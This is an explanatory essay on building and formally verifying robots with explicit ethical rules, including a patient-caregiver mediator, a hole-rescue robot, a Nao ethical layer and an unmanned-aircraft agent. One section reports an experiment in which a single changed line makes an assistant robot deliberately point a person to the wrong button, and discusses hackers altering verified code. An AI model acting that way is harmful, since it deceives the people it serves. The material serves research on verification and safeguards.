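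Each record names its source, so a reader can check where the rules came from. The three rules about anger cite a manual on outpatient treatment for substance abuse, a web page on anger from the American Psychological Association, and an article on handling angry patients. The rules about withdrawing and leaving draw on Linda Tickle-Degnen's writing about rapport in therapy. A manual on addiction treatment is an odd source for rules about how someone with Parkinson's should talk to their caregiver. An occupational therapy expert on Parkinson's who reviewed the rules had a similar worry, and told Shim and Arkin to change the responses so that they didn't blame patients. The expert also wanted safety to take priority over everything else, and the rules to use the patient's medical history. Shim and Arkin revised the rules accordingly, and the list of risks behind the safety rule now comes from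 each patient's diagnosis and doctor's instructions.

### From a raised voice to a reply

Shim and Arkin suggest testing the robot during a task such as sorting a week's medication. Suppose Mr Lindqvist, an invented patient, is doing this with his wife. The decibel figures and times in this example are also invented, because Shim and Arkin left the thresholds to be set by experiment.

1. In the first few minutes the robot measures Mr Lindqvist's average volume, 60 decibels. It will count anything more than 12 decibels above this, for longer than 4 seconds, as yelling.
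2. Mrs Lindqvist tells him that he has put Tuesday's tablets in Wednesday's box. He answers at 75 decibels for 6 seconds.
3. A component called the evidence generator turns the sound into two yes/no assertions, that his voice is over the threshold and that it has stayed there too long. It posts both on a "blackboard", a shared memory.
4. The rule interpreter compares the blackboard with the logical form of every active rule. The yelling rule requires both assertions, so it fires and sends a signal to the action generator.
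5. The action generator fetches the set of responses for anger, which contains two sentences and two movements, and picks one of each at random. The robot turns its head to Mr Lindqvist and says, "Let's calm down now."

If he keeps shouting, the robot treats that response as ineffective and tries another. If several rules fire at once, it ranks them by priority, with safety first, and breaks ties at random. It speaks only one sentence, from the highest-priority set, but may add movements from the other sets if they don't need the same motors. If Mr Lindqvist had sworn while reaching for a tablet his doctor had forbidden, the robot would have warned him about the tablet and said nothing about the swearing.

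The robot follows these steps regardless of what Mrs Lindqvist said or how she said it. If she had spent the morning sneering at his shaking hands and he finally lost his temper, the robot would still tell him to calm down.

### Nine people watch the robot at work

In *An intervening ethical governor for a robot mediator in patient-caregiver relationship*, Shim, Arkin and Pettinati (2017) put the governor on a Nao, the type of humanoid the Andersons had used. According to Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, the researchers filmed four acted scenes in which the robot steps in. In one the patient has an angry outburst, in another the patient withdraws, and the other two concern staying in the session and following safety requirements. Nine elderly people watched the videos and answered a standard set of open-ended questions in interviews. The results are qualitative.

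The viewers approved of the safety intervention and thought it the most essential. In the other three scenes, they thought the robot sounded judgmental, commanding and critical of the patient, which they found unacceptable. They also objected that the robot always addressed the patient. They would have preferred it to signal subtly to the caregiver, who could then put things right. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz have no obvious motive to make the study look bad, because Scheutz collaborated on the project.

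Shim and Arkin had revised the responses once to avoid blaming patients, but the viewers still heard blame. This suggests that gentler wording won't solve the problem as long as the rules single out the patient. *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, by Pettinati and Arkin, later presented a model that checks the relationship between patient and caregiver for problematic states and then chooses an intervention.

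Other studies that Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz review are more favourable to robots that intervene. In one, by Tahir and colleagues, a Nao robot told people in conversation to calm down or lower their voices, and they liked the feedback. But the researchers had asked them to talk too loudly and interrupt, so they were not being told off for their own behaviour. In another, by Moharana and colleagues, people caring for relatives with dementia wanted a robot to act as a neutral third party and get the person to take medication or exercise. The relatives may not welcome a robot that nags them, even if their caregivers do.

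Nine viewers are enough to show that the complaint exists, but too few to show how common it is among patients. Shim and Arkin had planned to show the videos to people with Parkinson's and their caregivers, and eventually to try the robot in a clinic. Shim's summary describes the interviewees as 60 or over but mentions no diagnosis. The interviews also couldn't show much about how well the robot detects anger, because in an acted scene everyone already knows that the patient is supposed to be angry.

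### The part that someone could prove

There is no sign that anyone formally verified the mediator. Shim and Arkin's 2015 paper contains an expert review but no proof. Shim's summary of the later work mentions the interviews, as well as simulations that the team used to confirm that the robot stepped in at the right time and in the right way. Nallur's survey counts formal verification as a separate technique but lists this governor only as evaluated with users. The norms are about as explicit as norms can be, which makes a proof possible, but someone still has to build a model, state the properties and run the check.

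The rule engine would be an easy place to start. It takes twelve yes/no assertions, two for each rule, and the rules combine them using only "and" and "or". A program could check all 2¹² = 4,096 combinations in well under a second. It could confirm that the robot stays silent in the 243 combinations that trigger no rule, that it never speaks two sentences at once, and that its sentence comes from the safety set whenever the blackboard shows a risk.

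Because the robot remembers failed responses, the checker has to look at sequences. The property □(risk → warn) requires the robot to give a warning whenever the blackboard shows a risk. The 2015 design, as written, violates this property. Its safety set contains one sentence and two movements, which make only two combinations. Suppose that Mr Lindqvist reaches for the forbidden tablet and the robot warns him while turning its head. He carries on, so the robot drops that response and warns him with a "stop" gesture. If he still carries on, the robot drops that one too and has no responses left. (If it drops sentences separately from movements, it has no sentence left after a single failed warning.) Shim and Arkin describe no fallback for an empty set. The anger set has four combinations, and the sets for withdrawal and leaving have six each, so the safety rule has the fewest responses despite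 having the highest priority.

The simple fix is to let the robot repeat safety warnings. A model checker would find the fault immediately, but a person watching four short videos would probably never see it. The military governor doesn't have this problem, because a robot that does nothing can't shoot anyone. A mediator can fail by staying silent, so a proof has to show both that the robot acts when it should and that it refrains when it should.

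Even with the repair, a proof about the rule engine would take the twelve assertions on the blackboard as given. The yelling rule is meant to catch anger, but it tests volume. Mr Lindqvist may be loud because his wife is hard of hearing, or he may be furious and speaking very quietly. If he is already shouting when the session begins, the robot will take shouting as his normal volume and may miss the rest of the quarrel. Withdrawal is even harder to detect. Parkinson's often weakens the voice as well as the face, so the robot could ask a patient who is chatting happily why he's so quiet. Shim and Arkin suggest confirming withdrawal from posture and gaze, but the disease also affects movement.

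Answering these questions takes experiments. Researchers could record real conversations, ask people who know the patients to mark where the patients were angry or withdrawn, and count how often the robot's readings matched those marks. That would give a useful error rate for those patients in those rooms, but not a proof.

Sensing difficulties also influenced the choice of norms. Shim and Arkin say they chose these six rules partly because a robot can detect violations systematically, and they put off subtler signals, such as a slight change in the nuance of a sentence, until the technology improves. But subtle signals matter a great deal to dignity, and a caregiver who finishes all of Mr Lindqvist's sentences for him in a pleasant voice breaks none of the rules.

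## A robot that keeps people from falling into a hole, and the proofs about it

Shim and Arkin's mediator responds to what people have already said or done, but Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, wanted a robot that responds to what is about to happen. Winfield (2025) recalled in a talk that until 2014 he thought it impossible to build a robot that chooses its actions by ethical rules. He changed his mind partly by imagining someone about to walk into a hole in the pavement because they aren't looking where they're going. A bystander who steps in is probably decent, but also has to predict what will happen to the walker. Engineers can give a robot a simple version of this ability to predict by running a simulation inside it.

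Winfield's group built the robot, and he then worked with the verification specialists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher to prove properties of its choices. They proved a good deal about the program that makes the choices, but much less about what happens to the people near the robot.

### Simulating each action before taking it

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, built the simulation into what they call a consequence engine. The engine takes the current positions of the robot and anyone nearby, simulates each action the robot could take next, and scores the result separately for the robot and for the person. In their example, 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole. A person is heading for the hole, and the robot has four options:

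| Robot's action | Robot | Person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | robot safe, person falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | robot and person collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | robot safe, person falls |

The robot then chooses an action using an if-then rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the person. Only "ahead right" brings the person's score below 10, so the robot moves into her path even though this leads to a collision. A robot that considered only its own scores would have turned left or stood still.

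Arkin's ethical governor can only pass or block what the robot has already proposed, while the consequence engine compares all the available actions, including one the robot would take only to help somebody. Winfield and colleagues point out that this closely matches Asimov's first law, which also forbids harm through inaction. They call the robot "minimally ethical" and don't claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical.

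### Thirty-three runs with two people in danger

For the trials, Winfield and colleagues used small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One robot, A, had the consequence engine, and another, H, stood in for the person. H could steer around obstacles but couldn't detect the hole, a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. Cameras tracked the robots, and every half second a laptop simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 places that A could drive to. A rescued H by driving close enough to set off H's obstacle avoidance.

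The team had 30 destinations to score, so they used a formula instead of a hand-written table. A destination scored well if it was close to A's goal, and badly if driving there would take A into the hole. When H was in danger, destinations towards H scored even better. A then drove to the destination with the highest score.

On its own, A avoided the hole every time. When H headed for the hole, A diverted H in every run and then carried on to its own goal. The team then added H2, another stand-in for a person, at the same distance from the hole as H. In 33 runs, A saved one of the two in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14, according to Winfield's 2014 blog post, also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*.

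In those 14 runs A had enough time to save one of them, but it started towards one, switched to the other almost immediately, and reached neither. Winfield says it "dithers". The successes depended on chance, because the robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, and sometimes the engine detected danger for one of them slightly earlier.

Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide it. That makes sense for a rule that puts children before adults, for example, but A can stop dithering without favouring anyone if it just finishes one rescue before starting another. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov had the same idea earlier. In his novel *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot facing two equal harms picks one at random and sticks to its choice. The same policy would probably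 have saved one "person" in each of the 14 runs.

### Rebuilding the engine for a model checker

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, wanted more certainty than any number of test runs can give. Their model checker explores every possible execution of a Java program, but the e-puck software was in Python, so they rewrote the engine as a separate component in a small language of their own that runs on Java. They built the whole prototype in less than a week.

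The new engine replaces the if-then rule with an order of priority among kinds of actor, in this case humans before robots. It makes a choice in four steps:

1. Simulate each available action and list what happens to the humans and to the robot.
2. Add up the humans' scores for each action, and keep only the actions with the lowest total.
3. Of those, keep only the actions with the lowest total for the robot.
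4. Hand over what is left to the robot's ordinary action selection, which picks the action that brings it closest to its goal.

Here is an invented choice among four actions, with the scores from 2014:

| Action | Human total | Robot total |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 10 (fall) | 0 |
| Turn left, towards the goal | 10 (fall) | 0 |
| Block the person at the edge of the hole | 4 (collision) | 14 (collision and fall) |
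| Block the person a metre earlier | 4 (collision) | 4 (collision) |

The lowest human total is 4, so the engine rules out standing still and turning left. Of the two blocking moves, the earlier one is better for the robot, so the engine rules out the other and the robot makes the earlier move. If the order of priority put robots before humans, the engine would still allow standing still and turning left, the robot would turn left to get closer to its goal, and the person would fall. How ethically the robot acts therefore depends mostly on the order of priority, which somebody has to decide beforehand, as Dennis and colleagues acknowledge.

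A strict order also prevents the engine from weighing harm to humans against harm to robots. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that could avoid its own destruction by moving slightly too close to someone. Many people would find this acceptable, but the engine can't express that trade-off. It also can't treat the same outcome as worse in one context than in another. Dennis and colleagues expect this to matter for robots at home, where a person's privacy can conflict with the need to report a problem.

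### The proofs on a five-by-five grid

The model checker can only handle a finite number of states, but a laboratory floor has infinitely many positions, so Dennis and colleagues represented the floor as a grid of 25 squares with the hole in the middle. The robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each step the robot can move to any square, though it can't reach its goal in a single move, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

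Dennis and colleagues used a model checker to prove that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that no human ever falls into the hole, because this isn't true. Sometimes the hole lies between the robot and a human who is about to fall, and the robot can't reach the human in a straight line without falling in itself.

They therefore tried to prove a narrower property: if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, the robot will never believe that the human has fallen. The model checker proved this for both humans. Dennis and colleagues also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. In that model, human 1 never falls, and human 2 falls with probability 0.71875.

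These results are consistent because of the robot's first move. Neither human is in danger until they take a step, so the robot begins by heading for its goal. The best safe square for reaching it is in the far corner, where the hole blocks the way to human 2. By the time human 2 is in danger, the robot has no safe path, so the property doesn't require a rescue. A robot could satisfy this property by always staying where it can't reach anyone.

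Dennis and colleagues describe the far-corner move as an artefact of the set-up, and say the result would have been different if the robot had picked at random among equally good squares. But the move also illustrates a limit they mention elsewhere, which is that the engine simulates one action at a time and so can't detect that a harmless move now may leave it with only bad moves later. They conclude that the engine keeps humans out of harm's way "if it can do so", but on the grid the robot might well have saved human 2 by waiting a moment before setting off.

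### Checking the engine on its own

Results from such a crude grid don't transfer to other surroundings, so Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine in isolation, in an artificial environment with four unnamed actions. Each action can have any combination of four outcomes: a human falls, the robot falls, a human is in a collision, and the robot is in a collision. That makes 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of outcomes for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations for the four actions together. The model checker went through all of them.

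Model checking proved that the engine selects an action that puts a human in the hole only if every other action does so. It also proved that the engine selects an action that puts the robot in the hole only if every other action would make a human or the robot fall, or involve a human in a collision. The 2014 scores explain why the property about humans holds. An action that makes a human fall has a human total of at least 10, and one that doesn't has a total of at most 4, so the engine prefers any action in which no human falls. The model checker confirmed that the program works this way in every combination.

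This result is more useful than the ones from the grid because it holds wherever the robot is, provided its predictions are right. But the search considered at most one human fall and one human collision per action. Suppose several people are standing nearby, and the robot can save one of them from the hole only by bumping into three others at low speed. Three collisions score 12 and one fall scores 10, so the engine would let the person fall, and the property that holds in all 65,536 combinations would no longer hold. Dennis and colleagues add up the scores so that the robot harms as few people as possible, and they don't discuss this case.

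Each of these proofs about the isolated engine also covers only a single choice. If two people are equally close to the hole and the robot can save only one, every available action leaves somebody in the hole, so any choice satisfies the property about humans. A robot that switched from one person to the other every half second would satisfy the property with every choice, even though both people would fall in.

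### A planner, an event recorder and Asimov's laws

The 2015 proofs covered a Java program that had never controlled a robot. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), set out to verify rules taken from a robot's own Python code.

Bremner and colleagues started from the design in Vanderelst and Winfield's *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), which put the consequence engine into a separate "ethical layer" on a Nao robot, partly because a separate layer is easier to verify. The design still reduced each option to a single number. If the person was safe and had given no order, the number was the sum of the robot's safety and the person's. Otherwise it was the person's safety alone. This norm is explicit, but Bremner and colleagues found it a poor fit for model checking, because arbitrary numbers make the number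 of states infinite or at least very large. They replaced the formula with a series of comparisons made by a BDI agent.

In the new layer, a choice goes like this:

1. The robot's ordinary controller proposes tasks, such as walking to one object or another.
2. A simulation predicts where each task will leave the robot and the person, and how close to danger.
3. If every proposed task leaves the person too close to danger, a planner proposes three more. One is to go to the earliest point on the person's path that the robot can reach in time, and the others are to go to points further along.
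4. The decision module compares the tasks and selects the best.
5. An event recorder logs the whole process.

The planner suggests rescues so that the controller doesn't have to. In the e-puck trials, the engine could score every square of a small grid, which would be impractical in most places. The planner only needs to run when someone is in danger. However, it relies on a rule of thumb written for this one scenario, and Bremner and colleagues admit that its plans are unlikely to be optimal.

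The researchers used Asimov's three laws as the ethical code for their tests because the laws are simple and well known, and claim no special status for them. The decision module compares two tasks by how safe they keep the person. If both are good enough, it compares how well they carry out any order, and if that doesn't settle it, how safe they keep the robot. In most of the trials, "good enough" for the person meant staying at least 1.5 metres from danger. Two added rules break any remaining ties. If the person is close to danger, the robot prefers a shorter walk, since it might fall over on the way. Otherwise, it prefers the task that gives it a longer wait before the person arrives, which leaves room for errors in its predictions.

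The event recorder, called an ethical black box, works like an aircraft's flight recorder. It keeps a timestamped log of the robot's position and beliefs, the tasks it considered, their scores and the rule it applied. After an accident, an investigator could use the log to check whether the robot misjudged the person's path or ranked its options wrongly. A proof about the ranking can rule out only the second explanation.

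Bremner and colleagues tested the layer on a Nao, with another Nao as the person. Of the two objects in the arena, A was dangerous and B was safe. They report one representative run of each trial:

| Trial | Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | its own goal is A | went to B |
| Obedience | the person orders it to A | went to A |
| Rescue | the person walks towards A | stopped the person, then went to B |
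| Rescue and obedience | the person orders it to A and walks there too | stopped the person, then went to A |
| Rescue with the added rules | the person walks towards A | stopped the person closer to A, then went to B |

The added rules helped. In earlier rescues, the robot misjudged its timing and reached the person from the side, but with extra waiting time it got onto the path in front of her.

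The "person" was easy to rescue because it stopped whenever another robot came within half a metre. Once it had stopped, the ethical robot no longer counted it as in danger and walked away. A real person might step around the robot, or wait for it to leave and carry on towards A. The layer reassesses the situation about once a second, so the robot might try again, but these trials didn't test that.

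### From two tasks to three

Software converted the agent's Python rules automatically into a form that the model checker could handle. For the case in which a person has given an order, Bremner and colleagues set out to prove three properties, one for each law:

- The robot never selects a task that puts the person in significant danger if another task would put the person in less.
- If the selected task carries out the order less well than another task, the other task would put the person in more danger.
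- If the selected task puts the robot in more danger than another task, the other task would put the person in more danger or carry out the order less well.

With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states and each proof took less than a minute. With three tasks, the researchers gave up after a week because the number of possible inputs grows so quickly. For each pair of tasks, the comparisons of the person's safety, the order and the robot's safety can each come out three ways (better, worse or equal), and the tie-break can come out two ways, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations. Whether the person is close to danger doubles the total. Two tasks form one pair and so have 54 × 2 = 108 combinations, while three tasks form three pairs and have 54³ × 2 = 314,928.

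Bremner and colleagues also wanted to prove that the robot always selects a task, but the model checker quickly found a counterexample by supplying inputs that didn't give a consistent ranking. For example, task 1 could be better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. The module selects a task only if it beats all the others, so in such a case it selects nothing. The same lack of transitivity makes the Andersons' three-clause principle unsafe for ranking, but here the fault was in the test inputs, because comparisons of real distances can't form a cycle.

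Bremner and colleagues therefore added the assumption that the comparisons form a consistent ranking. With fewer cases to search, the model checker proved that the robot always selects a task, as well as the three properties based on Asimov's laws. The model had 1,708,076 states, and proving those three properties took between 64 and 76 hours each. In a supplement, they argue informally that the assumption is true of their robot, as long as no two tasks have exactly the same distance or time. If the two best tasks tied completely, the module would select neither. This is unlikely with measured distances, and they leave it to future work. They also suggest a monitor that would detect when the surroundings break an assumption behind the proof.

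Bremner and colleagues say three tasks are enough for the model checking because the planner always adds three. In the rescue trials, though, the module compared five, the planner's three and the two that the controller had proposed. Adding more tasks can't make the three properties false, because each property compares just two tasks and the module selects a task only if it beats each of the others. But this hand argument is about the rules on paper, while the model checker examined a model generated from the code.

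### Acting for the right reasons

Bremner and colleagues believe theirs is the first formally verified ethical robot, though they add in a footnote that this was in a simple laboratory scenario. They verified only the decision module, not the simulation, planner, cameras or legs. They accept that nobody can prove an agent will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world, but say "we can show its actions are taken for the right reasons".

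By this they mean that the agent's choice follows from its code of ethics and the information it has, even if that information is wrong. For example, the robot guesses where a person is going by extending a line in her direction of travel and choosing the object closest to it. If she walks towards B and turns to A at the last moment, the robot may stay out of her way until it is too late, even though every choice it made satisfied the proof.

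This division of work is sensible because engineers already have methods for testing sensors and motors, while errors in the decision-making are hard to find by testing, as the robot with four instructions showed. But the "right reasons" are right only by the standards of the code, and Bremner and colleagues themselves don't regard Asimov's laws as a workable code of ethics. The module also chooses only from the tasks it receives. If the planner's three points are all badly placed, all five tasks will be bad, and the module will correctly select the least bad one.

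### Is this ethics or only safety?

Amanda Sharkey, who writes about robot ethics, objects that Asimov's laws seem to be mostly about short-term physical safety. A robot can also upset or traumatise people, or cause physical harm much later. On this view, a robot that keeps people out of a hole is a safety device, much like a saw that stops when it touches a finger. In *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2020), Sharkey finds that robots described as "minimally ethical" work only in quite limited domains. According to Conscious Entities' *Do We Need Ethical AI?* (2019), a review of one of her papers, she would rather keep robots away from ethical decisions than try to make them decide well.

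Winfield had already asked the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper whether his robot counted as ethical. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), he quotes her answer that it did in a limited sense. She argued that consequences matter to some extent in any plausible moral theory, so a robot that responds to them is responding to one kind of moral consideration, even if it can't choose the right action all things considered. Winfield calls the robot an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, but also an "ethical zombie", because it has to follow its rules and can't justify its decisions afterwards.

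Reilly-Cooper's answer seems right about the label, because the robot gives up some of its own safety for somebody else's, which a saw doesn't do. Vanderelst and Winfield also argue that the same design could handle other kinds of harm, and use the Andersons' case of a patient who refuses a tablet as an example. The robot would keep reminding the patient as long as the predicted harm or benefit stayed above a threshold. A health worker or a database would supply the predictions, much as an overseer does for the Andersons' Nao robot.

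Sharkey's objection is stronger when applied to what the designers left out. Bremner and colleagues' simulation assumes that the person doesn't know which objects are dangerous, which makes it easy to justify stopping her. But suppose she knows that object A is dangerous and is going there anyway to fetch a child. The robot would still block her way, and this would count as correct under the proofs. So even the hole scenario raises an ethical question about when to interfere with someone's choice, which the designers answered by assuming she doesn't know about the danger.

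### One changed line turns the robot against the person

The designers of an ethical layer can't control what other people do with it. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested this with a version of the shell game, the con in which a swindler hides a ball under a cup. Two Nao robots shared an arena with two buttons, one correct and one incorrect. One robot played a person who didn't know which button was correct, and the other played an assistant who did. The assistant could do nothing, go to either button, or point at either button.

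For each option, the assistant predicted where it and the person would end up, and gave each of them a score between 0 and 1:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance from the incorrect button. Someone who ends up on that button (d = 0) scores about 0.08, and someone well away from it (d = 1) scores over 0.99. The assistant then chose the option with the highest overall value. Vanderelst and Winfield ran the experiment with three definitions of that value, which differ in a single line of code:

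| Overall value | What the assistant did |
|---|---|
| the person's score | pointed out the correct button when the person headed for the wrong one |
| the assistant's own score | went to the correct button itself and ignored the person |
| minus the person's score | pointed to the wrong button when the person headed for the correct one |

The harmful robot needs the same abilities as the helpful one. To mislead the person, it has to predict where she is going and how she will respond to a hint, and the ethical layer already predicts both. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building ethical robots necessarily makes it easier to build unethical ones.

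One reply is that robots will get these abilities anyway. A delivery robot has to predict where pedestrians are going to avoid them, so a dishonest manufacturer doesn't need an ethical layer to start from. This weakens the claim of "necessarily", but the experiments still show that the change takes little work once the layer exists.

Formal verification offers a partial defence. One could try to prove that the assistant never points to the wrong button when it believes the person is heading for the correct one. The third version would fail this check. But a proof applies only to the program that was checked. If a hacker changes the line after the robot has left the factory, the robot will cheat its owner despite the proof, so someone has to make sure that the installed program is the verified one. Vanderelst and Winfield consider having each robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server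 and shut down if this fails, but they doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They think prevention has to come from regulation and law.

Keeping explicit norms in a separate component helps both verifiers and attackers. The robot's ethics are contained in a few comparisons in one module, so Bremner and colleagues could verify them, but an attacker also knows exactly where to look. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield wrote that he had once thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks but was no longer sure. He had serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars, even with strong governance, because of what unscrupulous people might do to it.

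## An unmanned aircraft that picks the least bad plan

Unmanned aircraft are at least as safety-critical as driverless cars, and an aviation authority has to certify them before they can share airspace with other traffic. A proof that the control program obeys the Rules of the Air would be useful evidence, and Michael Fisher and his colleagues had already used model checking for this. But people also trust human pilots to disregard those rules when that would save a life. In *Verifiable Autonomy*, Fisher (2015) says it is clearly impossible to prove that a program behaves just as a pilot would.

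*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) addresses the smaller problem of what the program should do when all its remaining plans are bad. It describes an agent called Ethan that ranks its ethical concerns and picks the plan that violates the least serious ones.

### When the normal plans run out

Ethan is a BDI agent that normally follows plans its programmer wrote in advance. Dennis and colleagues assume that these plans are ethical and that somebody has verified them against the Rules of the Air. Ethical reasoning starts only if no plan applies, or if the agent has tried a plan and it isn't working. Then:

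1. The agent sends its goal to a separate planner, with a list of the ethical concerns that matter in the current phase of flight.
2. The planner returns new plans, each labelled with the concerns it risks violating.
3. The agent compares the labels and carries out the most ethical plan.
4. If that plan fails too, the agent crosses it off and takes the best of the rest.

The planner has no access to the agent's ranking of the concerns, because Dennis and colleagues thought an aircraft might sometimes need to keep its policy private.

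Arkin's governor can always fall back on doing nothing, but an aircraft running out of fuel cannot. Ethan's concerns are therefore soft constraints, which the agent may violate if every alternative is worse. The consequence engine also allows harm when the alternatives are worse, but it predicts the harm by simulation, while Ethan relies on the planner's labels.

A general concern such as "do not harm people" is too vague to use as a label. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger somebody when the aircraft is on the ground but not when it is in the air. The policy therefore lists concrete outcomes for each phase of flight and gives each one a whole-number rank, with higher ranks for worse violations.

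To compare two plans, the agent starts at the highest rank that either of them violates. The plan with fewer violations at that rank is more ethical. If they have the same number, the agent moves down to the next rank, and if they match all the way down, the plans are equally ethical. (The definition in the 2013 paper has two clauses, and the first can never hold as printed, because it compares a plan's violations with themselves. This does no damage, since the second clause covers every case that the first was evidently meant for.)

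### Brake failure and two other emergencies

Dennis and colleagues worked out three emergencies with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one, the aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. The policy for this phase ranks damage to the aircraft itself 1, a collision with airport hardware 2, a collision with people 3, and a collision with a manned aircraft 4. The planner offers three routes:

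| Route | What it risks | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | its own airframe, the runway lights | 1, 2 |
| Turn right | its own airframe, the member of staff | 1, 3 |
| Continue straight on | the manned aircraft | 4 |

Only the straight route has a violation of rank 4, so both turns are better than it. Of the two turns, only the right one has a violation of rank 3, so the agent turns left. Going straight violates the fewest concerns, but the agent counts violations only within a rank, so any number of minor violations is better than a single grave one.

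In another emergency, an aircraft approaches head-on during the cruise. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps coming. The agent has used up its normal plans, and the planner produces three more. Turning left breaks the rule about turning right (rank 2). Returning to base risks hitting an aircraft (rank 4). An emergency landing carries the same risk, could also hit objects on the ground (rank 3), and breaks the rule against flying below 500 feet (rank 2). The agent turns left, the intruder matches the turn, and the agent returns to base.

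In the remaining case, fuel is low and there is no safe landing site. The agent can land in a field with overhead power lines (violations of ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1), in a field with people in it (5 and 2), or on an empty public road (4 and 2). The field with people is the worst option because only it has a violation of rank 5. The other two options tie at rank 4, because both landings may damage critical infrastructure, but only the power-line field has a violation of rank 3, so the agent lands on the road.

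### What the model checker proved

The 2013 proofs cover the intruder emergency. Dennis and colleagues let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment, so that any plan might succeed or fail, and the model checker explored every order in which the agent might try them. The model had 54 states, and each proof took less than half a minute. There were four properties, one for each concern. The one for hitting objects on the ground reads

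□(B concern(φ₃) → B others-violate(φ₃, φ₄))

where B means "the agent believes", φ₃ is the concern about objects on the ground and φ₄ the concern about aircraft. If the agent picks a plan that risks hitting something on the ground, then every untried plan risks either that or hitting an aircraft. Together the four properties establish that whenever the chosen plan violates a concern, every untried plan violates one at least as serious.

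This is slightly less than proving that the agent picks the most ethical plan. If it had chosen the emergency landing after the failed left turn, all four properties would still hold because returning to base also risks hitting an aircraft, even though the landing is worse under the agent's own policy. Dennis and colleagues write that more properties of the same kind can close this gap. They also disliked having to add beliefs to the agent just so the model checker could refer to ethics, because extra beliefs can change how a program runs.

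The later proofs were more general. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) claim that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". According to Dennis and Slavkovik, the researchers replaced the planner with a component that generates plans at random, and the model checker covered every combination of violated concerns. *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) describes this as one of three ways to set up the search. The second varies whether each plan succeeds, as in the intruder proofs. The third fixes the plans and their consequences and varies which plans are available. The researchers used it for the emergency landing, to check that the aircraft lands on a road only if no empty field is available.

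According to *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, checking where the aircraft lands helps test whether the researchers wrote the right policy, not just whether the program follows it.

### A policy printed upside down

The 2013 paper contains an incorrect policy. Its program listing for the brake failure gives damage to the aircraft itself rank 4, airport hardware 3, people 2 and manned aircraft 1, the reverse of the ranks in the text. With these numbers, both turns have a violation of rank 4 and going straight on has a single violation of rank 1, so the agent would drive into the manned aircraft to protect its own airframe.

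This is almost certainly a misprint. In the text, the agent turns left, which it wouldn't do with the printed ranks, and the listing for the intruder emergency has them the right way round. The researchers' later accounts of the 2016 article also match the text. *Specifying Agent Ethics* repeats the article's definitions along with a policy that makes harm to people the gravest violation, and in Dennis's slides, which cite the article, the aircraft turns left. The error may come from an example earlier in the 2013 paper, which numbers four concerns from gravest to mildest and ranks them 4, 3, 2, 1. The brake-failure case numbers its concerns from mildest to gravest, and somebody may have kept the ranks in the old order.

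Even if the printed ranks had gone into a real aircraft, one could still prove that the agent violates a concern only if every other plan violates one at least as serious. The proof would succeed because the agent follows its policy perfectly, and the ranks in that policy define "serious".

Model checking can catch the mistake if the properties don't take their ranking from the program. The four intruder properties are written in terms of the relevant concerns, not the program's ranks, so whoever writes them has to set out the order of seriousness a second time. For the brake failure, one such property could be that the agent chooses a plan that risks hitting the manned aircraft only if every other plan does too. An agent with the printed ranks would fail this. But if an engineer had generated the properties automatically from the faulty list, the agent would have satisfied them all.

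Checking the right specific scenario might also catch the mistake. With its ranks reversed, the aircraft low on fuel would still choose an empty field over a road, because landing in an empty field violates nothing. The fault would appear only when the engineers checked whether the aircraft chooses the road over a field full of people.

A person can find this fault without a model checker. The policy is four lines long, and the lines have names like "doNotCollidePeople", so a reader who knows that 4 is the worst rank can see that something is wrong. If engineers had trained a neural network with the same backwards priorities, they would have nothing comparable to read and would have to discover the fault from the network's behaviour. Explicit norms have this advantage even without proof, but the reversed list was still published, which shows that the advantage depends on careful readers.

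### Labels, odds and a single order

The proofs rely on the planner's labels without checking them. In 2013 there was no general planner, only a hard-coded stand-in for each emergency. Even these hard-coded labels aren't quite right, because the one for turning right omits the runway lights, which are on both sides of the runway. The omission doesn't affect the choice as long as the planner has detected the member of staff, because the risk to that person already makes the right turn worse.

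If the planner fails to notice the person, the label for turning right contains only damage to the aircraft (rank 1), while turning left still has ranks 1 and 2. The agent turns right and may hit somebody, even though every proof about it remains true. If the lights had been labelled correctly, the two turns would have tied.

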